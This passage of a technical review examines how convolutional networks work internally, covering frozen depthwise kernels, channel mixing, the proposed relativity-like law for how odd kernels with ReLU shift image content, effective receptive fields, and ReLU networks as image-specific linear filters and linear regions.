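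The fall of 17 points could be due to using only eight shapes, to replacing those shapes with formulas, or to both. The comparison of the six methods does not separate these effects.

Training the rest of the network around frozen kernels removed nearly all of the loss. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Depthwise kernels in the tiny ConvNeXt V2 | Top-1 accuracy |
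|---|---|
| All trained | 82.79% ± 0.09 |
| Eight master key filters, frozen | 82.70% ± 0.02 |
| Eight formulas, frozen | 82.54% ± 0.03 |
| Eight formulas, with trainable widths | 82.61% ± 0.06 |

With the eight frozen filters, the network is 0.25 percentage points less accurate than with trained kernels, a difference of about 125 of the 50,000 test images. This is about as large as the variation between runs. When training could adjust kernel widths, the smoothing kernels varied a great deal in width across the network, but accuracy hardly changed. Lindeberg and colleagues conclude that the kernels' shapes matter more than their exact widths.

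The paper describes the network with frozen formulas as trained from scratch, but it depended on earlier training in two ways. Each frozen kernel used the formula closest to the corresponding kernel in a fully trained network. The rest of the network started with weights from a network that had already learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The comparison with the fully trainable network is fair because both had the same starting weights, but it does not show that someone with only the eight shapes, and no trained network to copy, could reach the same accuracy.

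The assignment of shapes to positions may contain much of what the trained network learned. Of the network's 6,624 depthwise kernels, 4,176 became plain smoothing kernels and 915 became sharpening kernels. There were 705 vertical derivatives across the centre, but only 154 horizontal ones. The strongest filters in VGG16's last layers similarly favour the vertical direction. Shuffling the shapes among the positions would show how much their arrangement matters, but none of the four versions in the table tests this.

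### Is the learning in the channel mixing?

The frozen-kernel results suggest that a few fixed shapes may be enough, but they are weaker evidence than they appear that training mainly learns how to mix channels, or that this mixing is what makes a network hard to read. In the tiny ConvNeXt V2, the depthwise kernels have 324,576 weights, while the pointwise steps in the same blocks have about 25.9 million. Freezing the kernels therefore fixes only about 1% of these weights. Most of what the network learns would have to be in the other 99%, whatever the kernels looked like.

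In an ordinary convolutional layer, the line between shape and mixing is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Suppose that each kernel is a sum of $N$ fixed patterns $P_n$ with learned coefficients $\omega$. The sum that produces output channel $o$ can then be written in two ways:

$$\sum_c\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}\omega_{o,c,n}P_n\Big)*x_c=\sum_c\sum_{n=1}^{N}\omega_{o,c,n}\,(P_n*x_c)$$

where $*$ stands for sliding a kernel over a channel. On the left, the layer learns the kernels. On the right, it filters every input channel with the same fixed patterns and learns only how to mix the results. With all nine DCT patterns, the right-hand side describes any 3×3 layer, so one could say of every such layer that it learns nothing but mixing. The claim has real content only when a few patterns are enough. With three patterns, a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels still has 786,432 coefficients to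 learn.

Mixing can also create shapes that are missing from the fixed list. Suppose that two channels carry the same image, and that one passes through the left-right pattern $G_x$ and the other through the up-down pattern $G_y$. A pointwise step with weights 0.6 and 0.8 then gives

$$0.6\,(G_x*x)+0.8\,(G_y*x)=(0.6\,G_x+0.8\,G_y)*x$$

which is the output of an edge detector at about 53°, although neither frozen kernel detects edges in that direction. Different weights would give any other direction on the circle of edges. Lindeberg and colleagues make a similar point about the eight filters. The difference between two oppositely shifted first derivatives is a second derivative, for example, which may be why the list needs no separate filter for it. They add that each depthwise kernel acts on its own channel, so the argument applies to the whole population of kernels, not to particular pairs.

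According to Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey found in 2022 that a convolutional network performs about as well when its spatial kernels stay frozen at their random starting values and it learns only the channel mixing. Linear independence helps explain this result. Nine random 3×3 kernels are almost certain to be linearly independent, so if they all act on the same channel, a weighted sum of their outputs can reproduce the output of any 3×3 kernel. Training therefore need not adjust the kernels, but the network may still rely on particular spatial shapes that the mixing weights assemble.

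### Training on random labels

Guth and Ménard provide better evidence by changing the task and seeing which weights change. They trained versions of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16, and found the main directions in which each layer's kernels varied. From the second layer onwards, they found nearly the same set of patterns in every layer. The set was also similar for 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 kernels, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A slightly distorted version appeared even when they gave the ImageNet photographs random labels, so that the network could only memorise each photograph's label.

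They then built a network with these patterns frozen in place. It filters each channel with the five strongest patterns and their negatives, applies a ReLU, and learns only the pointwise step that follows. They report that it recovers most of the original performance, but give no accuracy figure. The ReLU comes before the mixing so that the mixing cannot add the patterns together into new kernels. However, including the negatives partly defeats this purpose, because

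$$\max(0,a)-\max(0,-a)=a$$

for any response $a$. The pointwise step can therefore recover the response from before the ReLU and combine the five patterns after all.

Comparing the channel weights of two such networks is harder than comparing kernels, because the channels of separately trained networks do not correspond. Guth and Ménard go beyond reordering the channels. They feed the same images to both networks and look for the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that best turns one network's channel values into the other's:

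$$\min_{A^{T}A=I}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A\,\phi(x)-\phi'(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ and $\phi'(x)$ are the lists of channel values that the two networks produce for image $x$, $A$ is the rotation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. The method then applies the same rotation to the weights that take these channels as input, and compares the main directions in which the weights vary.

Two networks trained on ImageNet from different random weights had very similar channel directions. So did networks trained on different sets of photographs, including two sets of 100 ImageNet classes with no class in common. The networks trained on different photographs were less similar in the deeper layers, where the weights have to suit the particular classes.

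Networks trained on true labels and on random labels learned very different channel weights. Their similarity was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is roughly what a random rotation would give and 1 is the best match one could expect. Two networks trained on different sets of random labels, however, were highly similar up to the fifth layer. The separate experiment with trainable kernels had found almost the same spatial patterns for true and random labels. Together, these results support the idea that what a network learns about its particular task lies mainly in how it mixes channels.

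It is less clear how hard the mixing is to interpret. Guth and Ménard think the arbitrary arrangement of channels is a large part of why people call neural networks black boxes. Their rotation allows a comparison of two networks, but it does not show what any channel direction responds to. They find that keeping only the main directions barely reduces accuracy, so there may be far fewer things to explain than there are weights. But these directions are hard to show as pictures, unlike kernels, and Guth and Ménard did not try to interpret them individually.

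## How a kernel followed by ReLU moves image content

The mixing of channels is hard to interpret, but we can work out how a single kernel changes the position of image content. Frija-Altarac and Toews call this study "elementary information mechanics". In their account, the even part of a kernel spreads content out evenly (diffusion), while the odd part, followed by ReLU, moves it in one direction (translation) or back and forth (vibration). They also propose a law relating the speed of the movement to the share of the kernel that is odd.

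### One bright pixel in a row

The simplest case is an impulse in a single row of pixels, with kernels only two weights wide. Frija-Altarac and Toews use the signal-processing form of convolution, which rotates the kernel. It replaces each pixel with a copy of the kernel multiplied by the pixel's value, and adds the copies where they overlap. Deep-learning software computes a sliding sum without rotating the kernel, which would swap left and right in everything below.

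The kernel [1, 1] turns the impulse into two equal pixels, and further passes spread it out:

```
 start               1
 pass 1            1   1
 pass 2          1   2   1
 pass 3        1   3   3   1
 pass 4      1   4   6   4   1
```

These values are the binomial coefficients. Each one counts the routes by which the original pixel's value can reach that position. After six passes there are 64 routes, of which 20 lead to the middle and one leads to each end. ReLU has no effect because none of the values are negative. With more passes, the pattern approaches a bell curve centred on the original pixel.

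Frija-Altarac and Toews give the standard deviation of this curve after $t$ passes as $\sqrt t$. This is correct if distance is measured in half pixels, but in whole pixels it is $\sqrt t/2$. In their supplementary measurements, ten passes of a 2×2 averaging kernel gave 1.58 pixels, which matches $\sqrt{10}/2$.

The kernel [−1, 1] turns the impulse into −1 and 1, and ReLU sets the −1 to zero. A single 1 remains, half a pixel to the right of where it began. Repeating the pass moves it another half pixel. The kernel [1, −1] moves it left, so alternating the two makes it vibrate:

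```
           [-1, 1] every time      alternating signs

 start     1                       1
 pass 1      1                       1
 pass 2        1                   1
 pass 3          1                   1
```

Without ReLU, the impulse would spread equally to both sides instead of travelling like this. Two passes of [−1, 1] would give 1, −2, 1, and later passes would give the binomial coefficients with alternating signs.

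A wider pattern behaves differently from an impulse. The kernel turns three neighbouring 1s into −1, 0, 0, 1, and ReLU leaves only the 1 at the right-hand end. This 1 marks one edge of the original block of 1s, and it then moves along like an impulse.

Shukla and Toews (2026), in *A Unified Framework for the Mechanics of Information in Convolutional Neural Network Image Space*, model an untrained network by having each layer move the impulse left or right at random, so that it follows a random walk. With ten layers and even odds, the chance that all ten steps go the same way is 1 in 512, and the chance of five steps each way, which returns the impulse to where it started, is about 25%. The 2025 paper calls vibration the most probable outcome, but this is true only if vibration means equal numbers of left and right steps in any order, because strict alternation is no more likely than any other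 particular sequence.

### The proposed law

For kernels in two dimensions, Frija-Altarac and Toews use the even and odd parts described earlier and define

$$\beta=\frac{\lVert f_o\rVert}{\lVert f\rVert},\qquad \beta^2=\frac{\lVert f_o\rVert^2}{\lVert f_o\rVert^2+\lVert f_e\rVert^2}$$

where $f$ is the kernel, $f_o$ and $f_e$ are its odd and even parts, and the double bars stand for the square root of the energy. So $\beta^2$ is the odd share of the kernel's energy. The proposed law is

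$$\frac{v}{c}=\beta$$

Here $v$ is the distance the centre of mass moves in one pass. The centre of mass is the average position of the pixels, weighted by their values. The maximum speed $c$ is the distance from the kernel's centre to its edge, which is $(k-1)/2$ pixels for a $k\times k$ kernel, so a 3×3 kernel has a maximum speed of one pixel per pass.

The paper's abstract relates speed to the ratio of odd to total energy, which would be $\beta^2$, but the equation and the measurements support relating speed to $\beta$.

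To test the law, Frija-Altarac and Toews mixed the sum and the left-right gradient in five proportions. They applied each kernel ten times to an impulse and measured the centre of mass along the middle row. The results are in pixels:

| $\beta^2$ | Law ($10\beta$) | With ReLU | Without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5.00 | 4.71 | 4.71 |
| 0.5 | 7.07 | 7.72 | 7.45 |
| 0.75 | 8.66 | 8.86 | 4.69 |
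| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

With ReLU, the law is never off by more than about 9% here. Without ReLU, the displacement rises and then falls back to zero. The fall is partly due to the measurement, which weights each pixel by its absolute value. A −1 on the left then counts as much as a 1 on the right, and the average position lies between them. ReLU removes the −1, so the average position moves to the right.

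### Checking the law by hand

For this family of kernels, a short calculation gives the speed exactly over part of the range. If the kernel has an energy of 1, all three of its rows are

$$a-b,\quad a,\quad a+b\qquad\text{with}\quad a=\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta^2}}{3},\quad b=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt6}$$

No weight is negative as long as $b\le a$, which means $\beta^2\le0.4$. Up to that point, ReLU has nothing to remove, and each pass moves the centre of mass by the average position of the kernel's own weights:

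$$d=\frac{3(a+b)-3(a-b)}{9a}=\frac{2b}{3a}\approx0.816\,\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1-\beta^2}}$$

At $\beta^2=0.25$ this is 0.471 pixels per pass, or 4.71 in ten passes, exactly as measured. The law gives 0.5 per pass. The true shift is 18% less than the law predicts for very small $\beta$, equal to the prediction at $\beta^2=1/3$, and greater at $\beta^2=0.4$, where it is 0.667 against 0.632. The law is therefore fairly accurate for these kernels but not exact.

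The calculation also shows that a kernel's odd part can move content without ReLU, since the table has the same 4.71 in both columns. Frija-Altarac and Toews, however, present the shift as something that ordinary convolution does not produce. ReLU makes a difference only when the kernel has negative weights.

Above $\beta^2=0.4$, the left column is negative and the speed depends on the input pattern as well as the kernel. At $\beta^2=0.5$, the first pass moves the impulse 0.69 pixels, but the next nine move it 0.78 pixels on average, because the kernel is then acting on a pattern several pixels wide.

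The same arithmetic explains the results for 2×2 kernels, which Frija-Altarac and Toews describe as unusual. With only two columns, the shift is $\beta/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$ times the maximum until $\beta^2$ reaches 0.5. At that point the left column is zero, and the kernel moves everything to the right by the maximum amount. Increasing $\beta$ further makes the left column negative, but for an impulse, ReLU sets the resulting negative outputs to zero. The measurements fit this formula. Ten passes gave a shift of 2.89 pixels at $\beta^2=0.25$, where the law predicts 2.5, and the maximum of 5 pixels at 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

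A 5×5 kernel deviates in the other direction and never reaches the maximum of two pixels per pass. Its DCT gradient has positive cosine weights in two columns, 0.588 at one pixel from the centre and 0.951 at two, so the first pass moves an impulse by about 1.62 pixels, or 81% of the maximum. Shukla and Toews list among the limitations of their theory that the DCT gradient reaches the maximum only in 2×2 and 3×3 kernels.

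### Kernels that do not follow the law

All the 3×3 kernels in the table mix a uniform average with a gradient. Other kernels can have the same $\beta$ and move content at a completely different speed:

```
 vertical line      saddle           single weight

 -1   2  -1          1   0  -1        0   0   0
 -1   2  -1          0   0   0        0   0   1
 -1   2  -1         -1   0   1        0   0   0
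```

| Kernel | $\beta^2$ | Predicted shift per pass | Actual shift of an impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical line | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Saddle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Single weight | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1 |

Half of the vertical-line kernel's energy is odd (9 out of 18), as with the horizontal-line kernel described earlier. When the kernel is applied to an impulse, ReLU sets the two outer columns of the result to zero and leaves three equal pixels in the middle column. The centre of mass does not move, however many times the convolution and ReLU are repeated.

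The saddle does not move content, although it is entirely odd and would therefore be expected to move it at full speed. Its positive weights are in opposite corners, so their average position is the centre. Frija-Altarac's thesis gives the saddle as an example of an odd kernel with no displacement, and claims only that odd kernels "generally" move the centre of mass.

Both failures occur because "odd" is defined broadly. A kernel that looks the same after a half turn cannot move the centre of an impulse, because each weight equals the one on the opposite side. The vertical line and the saddle both look the same after a half turn, but a quarter turn changes them, so some or all of their energy counts as odd. Two of the six free numbers in the odd part of a 3×3 kernel describe patterns of this sort.

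Counting only the energy in the part of a kernel that changes sign when rotated by 180 degrees would correct the prediction for these two kernels but worsen it for the third. The third kernel has a single weight, and only half of its energy would count, although it moves all the image content at full speed.

The value of $\beta$ also stays the same when every weight changes sign. Reversing the signs of the mixture with $\beta^2=0.25$ makes all its weights negative. For an impulse input, ReLU then sets the whole output to zero, which leaves no centre of mass.

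The claim about even kernels needs a restriction too. Frija-Altarac and Toews argue that an even kernel never moves the centre of mass, with or without ReLU, and this appears as a theorem in the thesis. The proof starts with a single impulse and extends the result to whole images by summing over pixels. That works for convolution but not for ReLU, because the ReLU of a sum can differ from the sum of the ReLUs.

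A sharpening kernel with 5 at its centre, −1 on its four sides and 0 in its corners is a counterexample to the theorem. Applied to two neighbouring pixels with values 3 and 1 on a black background, it changes them to 5 × 3 − 1 = 14 and 5 × 1 − 3 = 2. All the pixels around them become negative or zero, so ReLU leaves only these two. The centre of mass moves from a quarter to an eighth of the way from the first pixel to the second. The theorem does hold for an impulse, for symmetrical patterns and for even kernels without negative weights.

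### Moving a disk

Frija-Altarac and Toews also applied the kernels 100 times to a disk with a radius of 19 pixels. At $\beta^2=0.5$, the disk's centre of mass moved 81.3 pixels. The law predicts 70.7 and the hand formula 81.6. The hand formula is close even though the kernel now has some negative weights, because inside a large bright area the positive weights nearly always outweigh the negative ones, so ReLU seldom has anything to remove.

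At $\beta^2=0.75$, the disk's centre of mass moved faster than the proposed limit of one pixel per pass. It moved 35.6 pixels in the first 25 passes, or 1.42 pixels per pass, and had moved 102.2 pixels after 100 passes. A 3×3 kernel cannot carry any value further than one pixel per pass, but the trailing side of the disk was fading while the leading side advanced, so the centre of mass moved further than any of the content did.

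A pure gradient kernel gave an even clearer violation. The first pass deleted the inside of the disk and kept its right-hand edge, so the centre of mass jumped 18.8 pixels. After that, the edge moved about one pixel per pass. By contrast, the single-weight kernel moved the whole disk exactly 100 pixels without changing its shape.

So $c$ limits how far a value can travel, but not how far the centre of mass moves, which is the quantity in the law. The good fit in the first table depends on starting from a single pixel.

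### The comparison with special relativity

Frija-Altarac and Toews took the law from an analogy with physics. In special relativity, a particle with mass $m$ and momentum $p$ has an energy $E$ given by

$$E^2=(mc^2)^2+(pc)^2$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The even and odd parts of a kernel satisfy an equation of the same form:

$$\lVert f\rVert^2=\lVert f_e\rVert^2+\lVert f_o\rVert^2$$

Their analogy pairs the whole kernel with energy, the even part with mass and the odd part with momentum. A particle's speed as a fraction of the speed of light is $pc/E$, which corresponds to $\lVert f_o\rVert/\lVert f\rVert$, or $\beta$. Relativity's Lorentz factor, $\gamma=1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$, corresponds to $\lVert f\rVert/\lVert f_e\rVert$.

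These correspondences follow from Pythagoras' theorem alone and hold for any division of a kernel into two perpendicular parts, such as its top row and its other two rows. They do not establish anything about movement by themselves. The 2025 paper assumes, but does not derive, the physical claim that a kernel's $\beta$ equals the measured speed when it substitutes $\beta$ into the relativistic formulas. The displacement tests support this claim approximately, for one family of kernels and an impulse.

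Where the hand formula is exact, it resembles Newton's physics more than Einstein's. The fraction $\beta/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$ equals $\lVert f_o\rVert/\lVert f_e\rVert$, the norm of the odd part divided by the norm of the even part. In the analogy, this is momentum divided by mass, which is Newton's formula for speed. For an impulse, the speed levels off at higher $\beta$ simply because ReLU removes the negative weights and a 3×3 kernel reaches only one pixel from its centre.

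The paper also wrongly writes the energy as $mc^2+pc$ and equates $pc$ with the kinetic energy, $(\gamma-1)mc^2$. For a particle with a rest energy of 1 moving at 60% of the speed of light, the total energy is 1.25 and the kinetic energy is 0.25, but $pc$ is 0.75. The comparison between $\beta$ and speed does not depend on this step, because it can use the squared equation, $E^2=(mc^2)^2+(pc)^2$, instead.

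Shukla and Toews are more cautious. They offer the pairing as a hypothesis, call the motion "Lorentz-like", and acknowledge that it is slightly too slow or too fast at intermediate values of $\beta$. They also compare the narrowing of a moving disk with length contraction, the shortening of fast objects along their direction of travel, but the disk narrows much less. In the earlier measurements at $\beta^2=0.5$, its standard deviation fell by 4%, from 10.89 after the first pass to 10.45 after the hundredth. An object moving at the corresponding speed would be 29% shorter.

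A more basic difference is that relativity concerns observers who move relative to one another and still agree on the speed of light, while all positions in a channel refer to one fixed grid of pixels. Shukla and Toews derive the Lorentz transformation in an appendix from the standard assumptions about observers and light, but the displacement tests do not check whether similar assumptions hold for images.

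Some of Shukla and Toews's other comparisons rest on shared mathematics. Gaussian smoothing is an exact solution of the heat equation, so repeated blurring spreads brightness as heat spreads through a metal plate. Replacing time by an imaginary quantity turns the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics into the heat equation. They also liken the growth of the blur to the expansion of the universe, but describe this as only an analogy. They illustrate these ideas with pictures of a sugar molecule, primate brains and a simulated galaxy, using Gaussian blurring and SIFT, an older method for finding distinctive points in images, rather than a trained network.

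### From one channel to a trained network

The displacement tests in the two papers and the thesis apply one kernel, or two opposite kernels in turn, to a single channel. They do not measure how far content moves inside a trained network with many channels.

In the thesis, Frija-Altarac expects the theory to extend to many channels by adding up their effects. But a filter adds the outputs of its kernels before the ReLU, and the shifts do not add up in the same way. Suppose that two input channels have equal impulses in the same place, and that a filter applies −1, 0, 1 to one and 1, 1, 1 to the other. On its own, the first kernel followed by ReLU would shift the impulse by one pixel, and the second would not shift it. Their outputs add up to 0, 1, 2, whose centre of mass has moved by two thirds of a pixel. If the second kernel were 1, 0, −1, the outputs would cancel.

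The bias, which the tests did not include, also changes the result. Adding a bias of −1.5 to 0, 1, 2 leaves only the last pixel nonzero after the ReLU, so the shift becomes a full pixel. In a trained network, the speed at which a single kernel moves image content therefore also depends on the other kernels in the filter, the bias and the image.

The evidence from trained networks is indirect. In VGG16 and ResNet50, the strongest kernels are mostly odd in the early layers and mostly even in the deep layers. If the single-channel results also held for these networks, the early layers would mainly shift content and the deep layers would mainly spread it.

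The thesis also suggests why the edge directions of VGG16's kernels tend to line up from one layer to the next. In tests with an impulse, a disk and random noise, Frija-Altarac found that when one gradient kernel follows another, the signal is weakest if their directions are at right angles. He proposes that the strength falls with the cosine of the angle, but some signal remains at 90 degrees, where an exact cosine rule would predict none. Starting from an impulse, two left-right gradients in a row leave a pattern with an energy of 19, while a left-right gradient followed by an up-down one leaves 6. Strength is the square root of energy, so the second signal is 56% as strong as the first. Aligned kernels preserve more of the signal, which could be why training tends to produce them, but this does not show that content travels across the image in VGG16.

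### How the effective receptive field grows

The theory might explain the size of the effective receptive field, the part of the input that appreciably affects a unit. Luo and colleagues studied how this size changes with depth and training. According to Frija-Altarac and Toews's summary of that work, the width of the effective field in an untrained network with $n$ layers grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$. The width of the full receptive field grows in proportion to $n$, so the fraction of it that the effective field fills shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

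The binomial pattern shows where the square root comes from. A pixel at the edge of the receptive field can reach the unit by only one route, whereas a pixel near the middle has many. For a uniform 3×3 kernel, each layer adds 2/3 to the variance of the horizontal position, so the standard deviation after $n$ layers is $\sqrt{2n/3}$. The table compares the full width with a span of two standard deviations on either side of the centre, which covers about 95% of the influence in that direction:

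| Layers | Receptive field | Span of two standard deviations each way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 pixels | about 10 pixels |
| 100 | 201 pixels | about 33 pixels |

Frija-Altarac and Toews also report that the effective field widens during training, typically until it matches the full receptive field. This goes further than the finding by Luo and colleagues that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the full one. The cause of the widening is unclear, but Frija-Altarac and Toews suggest that the odd parts of kernels produce it by carrying content in a definite direction. One passage of the thesis presents this explanation as a result, but the discussion chapter only proposes it and leaves the investigation for later.

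The thesis suggests that the effective field may grow faster in trained networks because directions align from layer to layer. Steps in the same direction give a distance proportional to $n$, while steps in random directions largely cancel and give a distance proportional to $\sqrt n$, as in diffusion. More odd energy cannot explain the faster growth, because random 3×3 kernels are already two-thirds odd on average and their effective field still grows slowly. Training also makes the strongest kernels in the deeper layers less odd.

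Alignment alone would move the effective field without widening it. In the impulse test, adding a gradient narrowed the pattern. After ten passes, its standard deviation was 2.11 pixels at $\beta^2=0.25$, compared with 2.58 for the sum alone. The field would widen only if some channels moved content one way, others moved it the opposite way, and a later layer combined them.

One of the supplementary experiments shows that this can work. Frija-Altarac and Toews replaced ReLU with the absolute value and applied a pure gradient to an impulse. Since

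$$|a|=\max(0,a)+\max(0,-a)$$

this is equivalent to running two ReLU channels with opposite kernels and adding their outputs after every pass. Content then spread in both directions at once, and after ten passes the standard deviation was 8.25 pixels, more than three times that of the sum kernel. The strongest filters in trained networks do contain kernels with opposite directions, but those kernels usually act on different channels, and the filter adds their outputs before the ReLU. A direct test would scramble the gradient directions in a trained VGG16, keep each kernel's odd share the same, and see whether the effective receptive field shrinks.

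## The network as a different linear filter for each image

For any one image, we can write the effect of a whole ReLU network exactly as a single linear filter plus a constant, because each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or replaces it with zero. Another image can change which ReLUs pass their input on, and so produce a different filter.

### Three pixels and two switches

A simple network might receive a row of three pixels, subtract each of the first two from its right-hand neighbour, apply ReLU to the two differences and add the results. Its output is the total rise in brightness from left to right, ignoring any falls.

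For the input (1, 3, 2), the differences are 2 and −1. ReLU keeps the first and removes the second, so the output is 2. Only the first difference counts, and a linear filter with the weights (−1, 1, 0) would give the same answer. For the input (3, 1, 2), the differences are −2 and 1. Now the other switch is on, the filter is (0, −1, 1) and the output is 1. There are four possible filters:

| Brightness from left to right | First switch | Second switch | Filter |
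|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, then falls | on | off | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Falls, then rises | off | on | (0, −1, 1) |
| Rises twice | on | on | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Falls twice | off | off | (0, 0, 0) |

The network as a whole is not linear. Adding the two inputs gives (4, 4, 4), for which the network outputs 0, whereas a linear network would output 2 + 1 = 3.

Many other filters turn (1, 3, 2) into 2, such as (2, 0, 0). The filter (−1, 1, 0) is more informative because it still gives the network's output when the pixels change a little. If the first pixel rises to 1.5, the network's output falls to 1.5. The filter (−1, 1, 0) also gives 1.5, but (2, 0, 0) gives 3.

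### One matrix for the whole network

A convolution is multiplication by a matrix, and so is a row of switches. The switch matrix has a 1 on its diagonal for every switch that is on and zeros everywhere else. For the input (1, 3, 2), the three steps of the small network are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&1&0\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

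A network with $L$ layers and no biases works the same way:

$$f(x)=K_L\,R_{L-1}\,K_{L-1}\cdots R_1\,K_1\,x=A_x\,x$$

The matrices $K$ contain the trained weights and are the same for every image. The switch matrices $R$ depend on the image $x$, and so does the product $A_x$. Max pooling can also be written as a matrix that picks out the largest value in each block.

Biases add an offset, $f(x)=A_x x+b_x$, with

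$$b_x=b_L+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}K_L\,R_{L-1}\,K_{L-1}\cdots K_{\ell+1}\,R_\ell\,b_\ell$$

Each bias passes through the later layers only where its own switch is on, so the offset also changes with the image. If both differences in the small network had a bias of −0.5, the offset would be −0.5 for the input (1, 3, 2) and −1 for (1, 2, 3), which turns both switches on.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, derived such formulas for ordinary convolutional networks and for ResNets. With its shortcut, each block of a simple ResNet has the matrix $I+RK$, where $I$ leaves the input unchanged. Two blocks give

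$$(I+R_2K_2)(I+R_1K_1)=I+R_1K_1+R_2K_2+R_2K_2R_1K_1$$

The four terms look like four networks of different depths that share weights, and ten blocks would give 1,024 terms. Balestriero and Baraniuk therefore describe a ResNet as an ensemble of convolutional networks. However, the terms are not independent, because the switches in the second block depend on the output of the first.

In a classifier, each row of $A_x$ belongs to one class. Balestriero and Baraniuk call this row a template, because the network multiplies it by the image pixel by pixel, sums the products and adds the offset to get the score for that class. The template for a class such as "husky" changes with the input image. Gradient saliency maps, which date from 2013, are pictures of the same rows.

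### Adding up the open paths

The same output is also a sum over paths. A path starts at one pixel, goes through one unit in each layer and ends at the output. It is open if every switch along it is on. In a network without biases, each open path contributes its pixel's value times all the weights along the way:

$$f(x)=\sum_p x_p\,s_p(x)\,w_p$$

Here $x_p$ is the pixel where path $p$ starts, $w_p$ is the product of its weights, and $s_p(x)$ is 1 if the path is open and 0 if it is closed. For the input (1, 3, 2), the open paths contribute −1 and 3, and the closed paths would have contributed −3 and 2 if open.

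Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, use this formula to separate the switches from the weights. They argue that this makes a network interpretable, since we can describe each input by the paths it opens. But one of their networks for handwritten digits, which is fully connected with four hidden layers of 128 units, has about 210 billion paths to each output.

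Open paths are still easy to count. *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations* (2024) sets every nonzero weight and every input to 1 and keeps the switches as the image set them. A single run of the network then gives the number of open paths.

### Regions of images that share a filter

We can treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Images with the same switch settings share a matrix and an offset, and they form a region of this space. In the three-pixel example, the planes $x_1=x_2$ and $x_2=x_3$ divide the space into four regions.

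The output is continuous across a boundary, because a switch flips where the value passing through it is zero, and there on and off give the same result. The network's function is therefore a set of flat pieces joined at their edges, which mathematicians call an affine spline. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) reviews a decade of work on this geometry.

Every unit in the first layer has a flat boundary, but boundaries from later layers bend. Suppose that the small network subtracts 1 from its sum and applies another ReLU. The new switch turns on when the total rise exceeds 1. Call the two differences $d_1$ and $d_2$. The boundary is then

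- $d_1=1$ where only the first of the original switches is on,
- $d_2=1$ where only the second is on,
- $d_1+d_2=1$ where both are on.

On a graph of $d_2$ against $d_1$, this boundary is a vertical line, then a diagonal, then a horizontal line. It bends where it meets the first layer's boundaries, and it cuts three of the four regions in two, making seven.

A third straight line could also make seven regions, so depth has no advantage yet. The advantage comes from repeated folding. Two ReLUs can compute the function

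$$T(x)=2\max(0,x)-4\max\left(0,x-\tfrac12\right)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. If we feed its output into a second copy, the result rises and falls twice, so it has four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, and ten layers with 20 ReLUs in all produce 1,024. A single layer of 20 ReLUs with one input can have at most 21 pieces, because each ReLU adds only one bend.

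### How many regions there are

*Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a network with $n$ ReLUs has at most $2^n$ regions. VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, counting every position in every channel, so this limit has about four million digits. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) surveys sharper results, which for convolutional networks include an exact maximum for one layer but only bounds for deeper networks.

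Real networks have far fewer regions than these limits allow. Hanin and Rolnick proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that, with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of units. Their experiments suggest that the number also stays far below exponential after training. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports the same even for tasks where more regions would help.

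Counting linear regions along a line is simple. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) divides the line into intervals, layer by layer. Within an interval, the input to each ReLU in the next layer changes at a constant rate, so it can cross zero at most once. Each crossing splits the interval.

Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, do the same on a flat, two-dimensional slice. They choose a polygon in the slice, for example around three images, and cut it along the first layer's boundaries. The first layer is linear inside each piece, so they can calculate where the second layer's boundaries fall, cut again, and continue to the last layer. The result is exact apart from rounding.

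They compared fully connected and convolutional networks on the same slices:

| Network | Parameters | Regions, handwritten digits | Regions, clothing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44,860 | 318 | 1,364 |
| Convolutional | 39,780 | 8,814 | 28,222 |

The convolutional network has fewer parameters but about 20 to 28 times as many regions. Each filter has a separate switch at every position in the image, so a few weights can create many boundaries. A single matrix therefore applies to a much smaller neighbourhood of images.

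SplineCam took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions for VGG16, and a slice through three photographs is only a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions. Within a slice, though, the method can find images exactly on the border between two classes, which can't be done by looking at weights. In one digit network, some images on the border between 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that training had put the border in a poor place.

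Regions also move during training. Balestriero and colleagues describe a fully connected network learning to read digits. When it first got nearly all of its training images right, small regions clustered around those images. After about 37 times as much training, the slice of input space had half as many regions, and nearly all of them lay along the border between classes, so the filter for a training image applied to a larger neighbourhood around it. They do not know why the regions move so late.

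### Neural echoes

Engineers often describe a linear filter by its impulse response, the image it outputs when given a single bright pixel. An ordinary filter has the same response everywhere, but a network's filter varies across the image. *The Neural Echo* (Wang, Gaa and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a separate response for every pixel of a given image.

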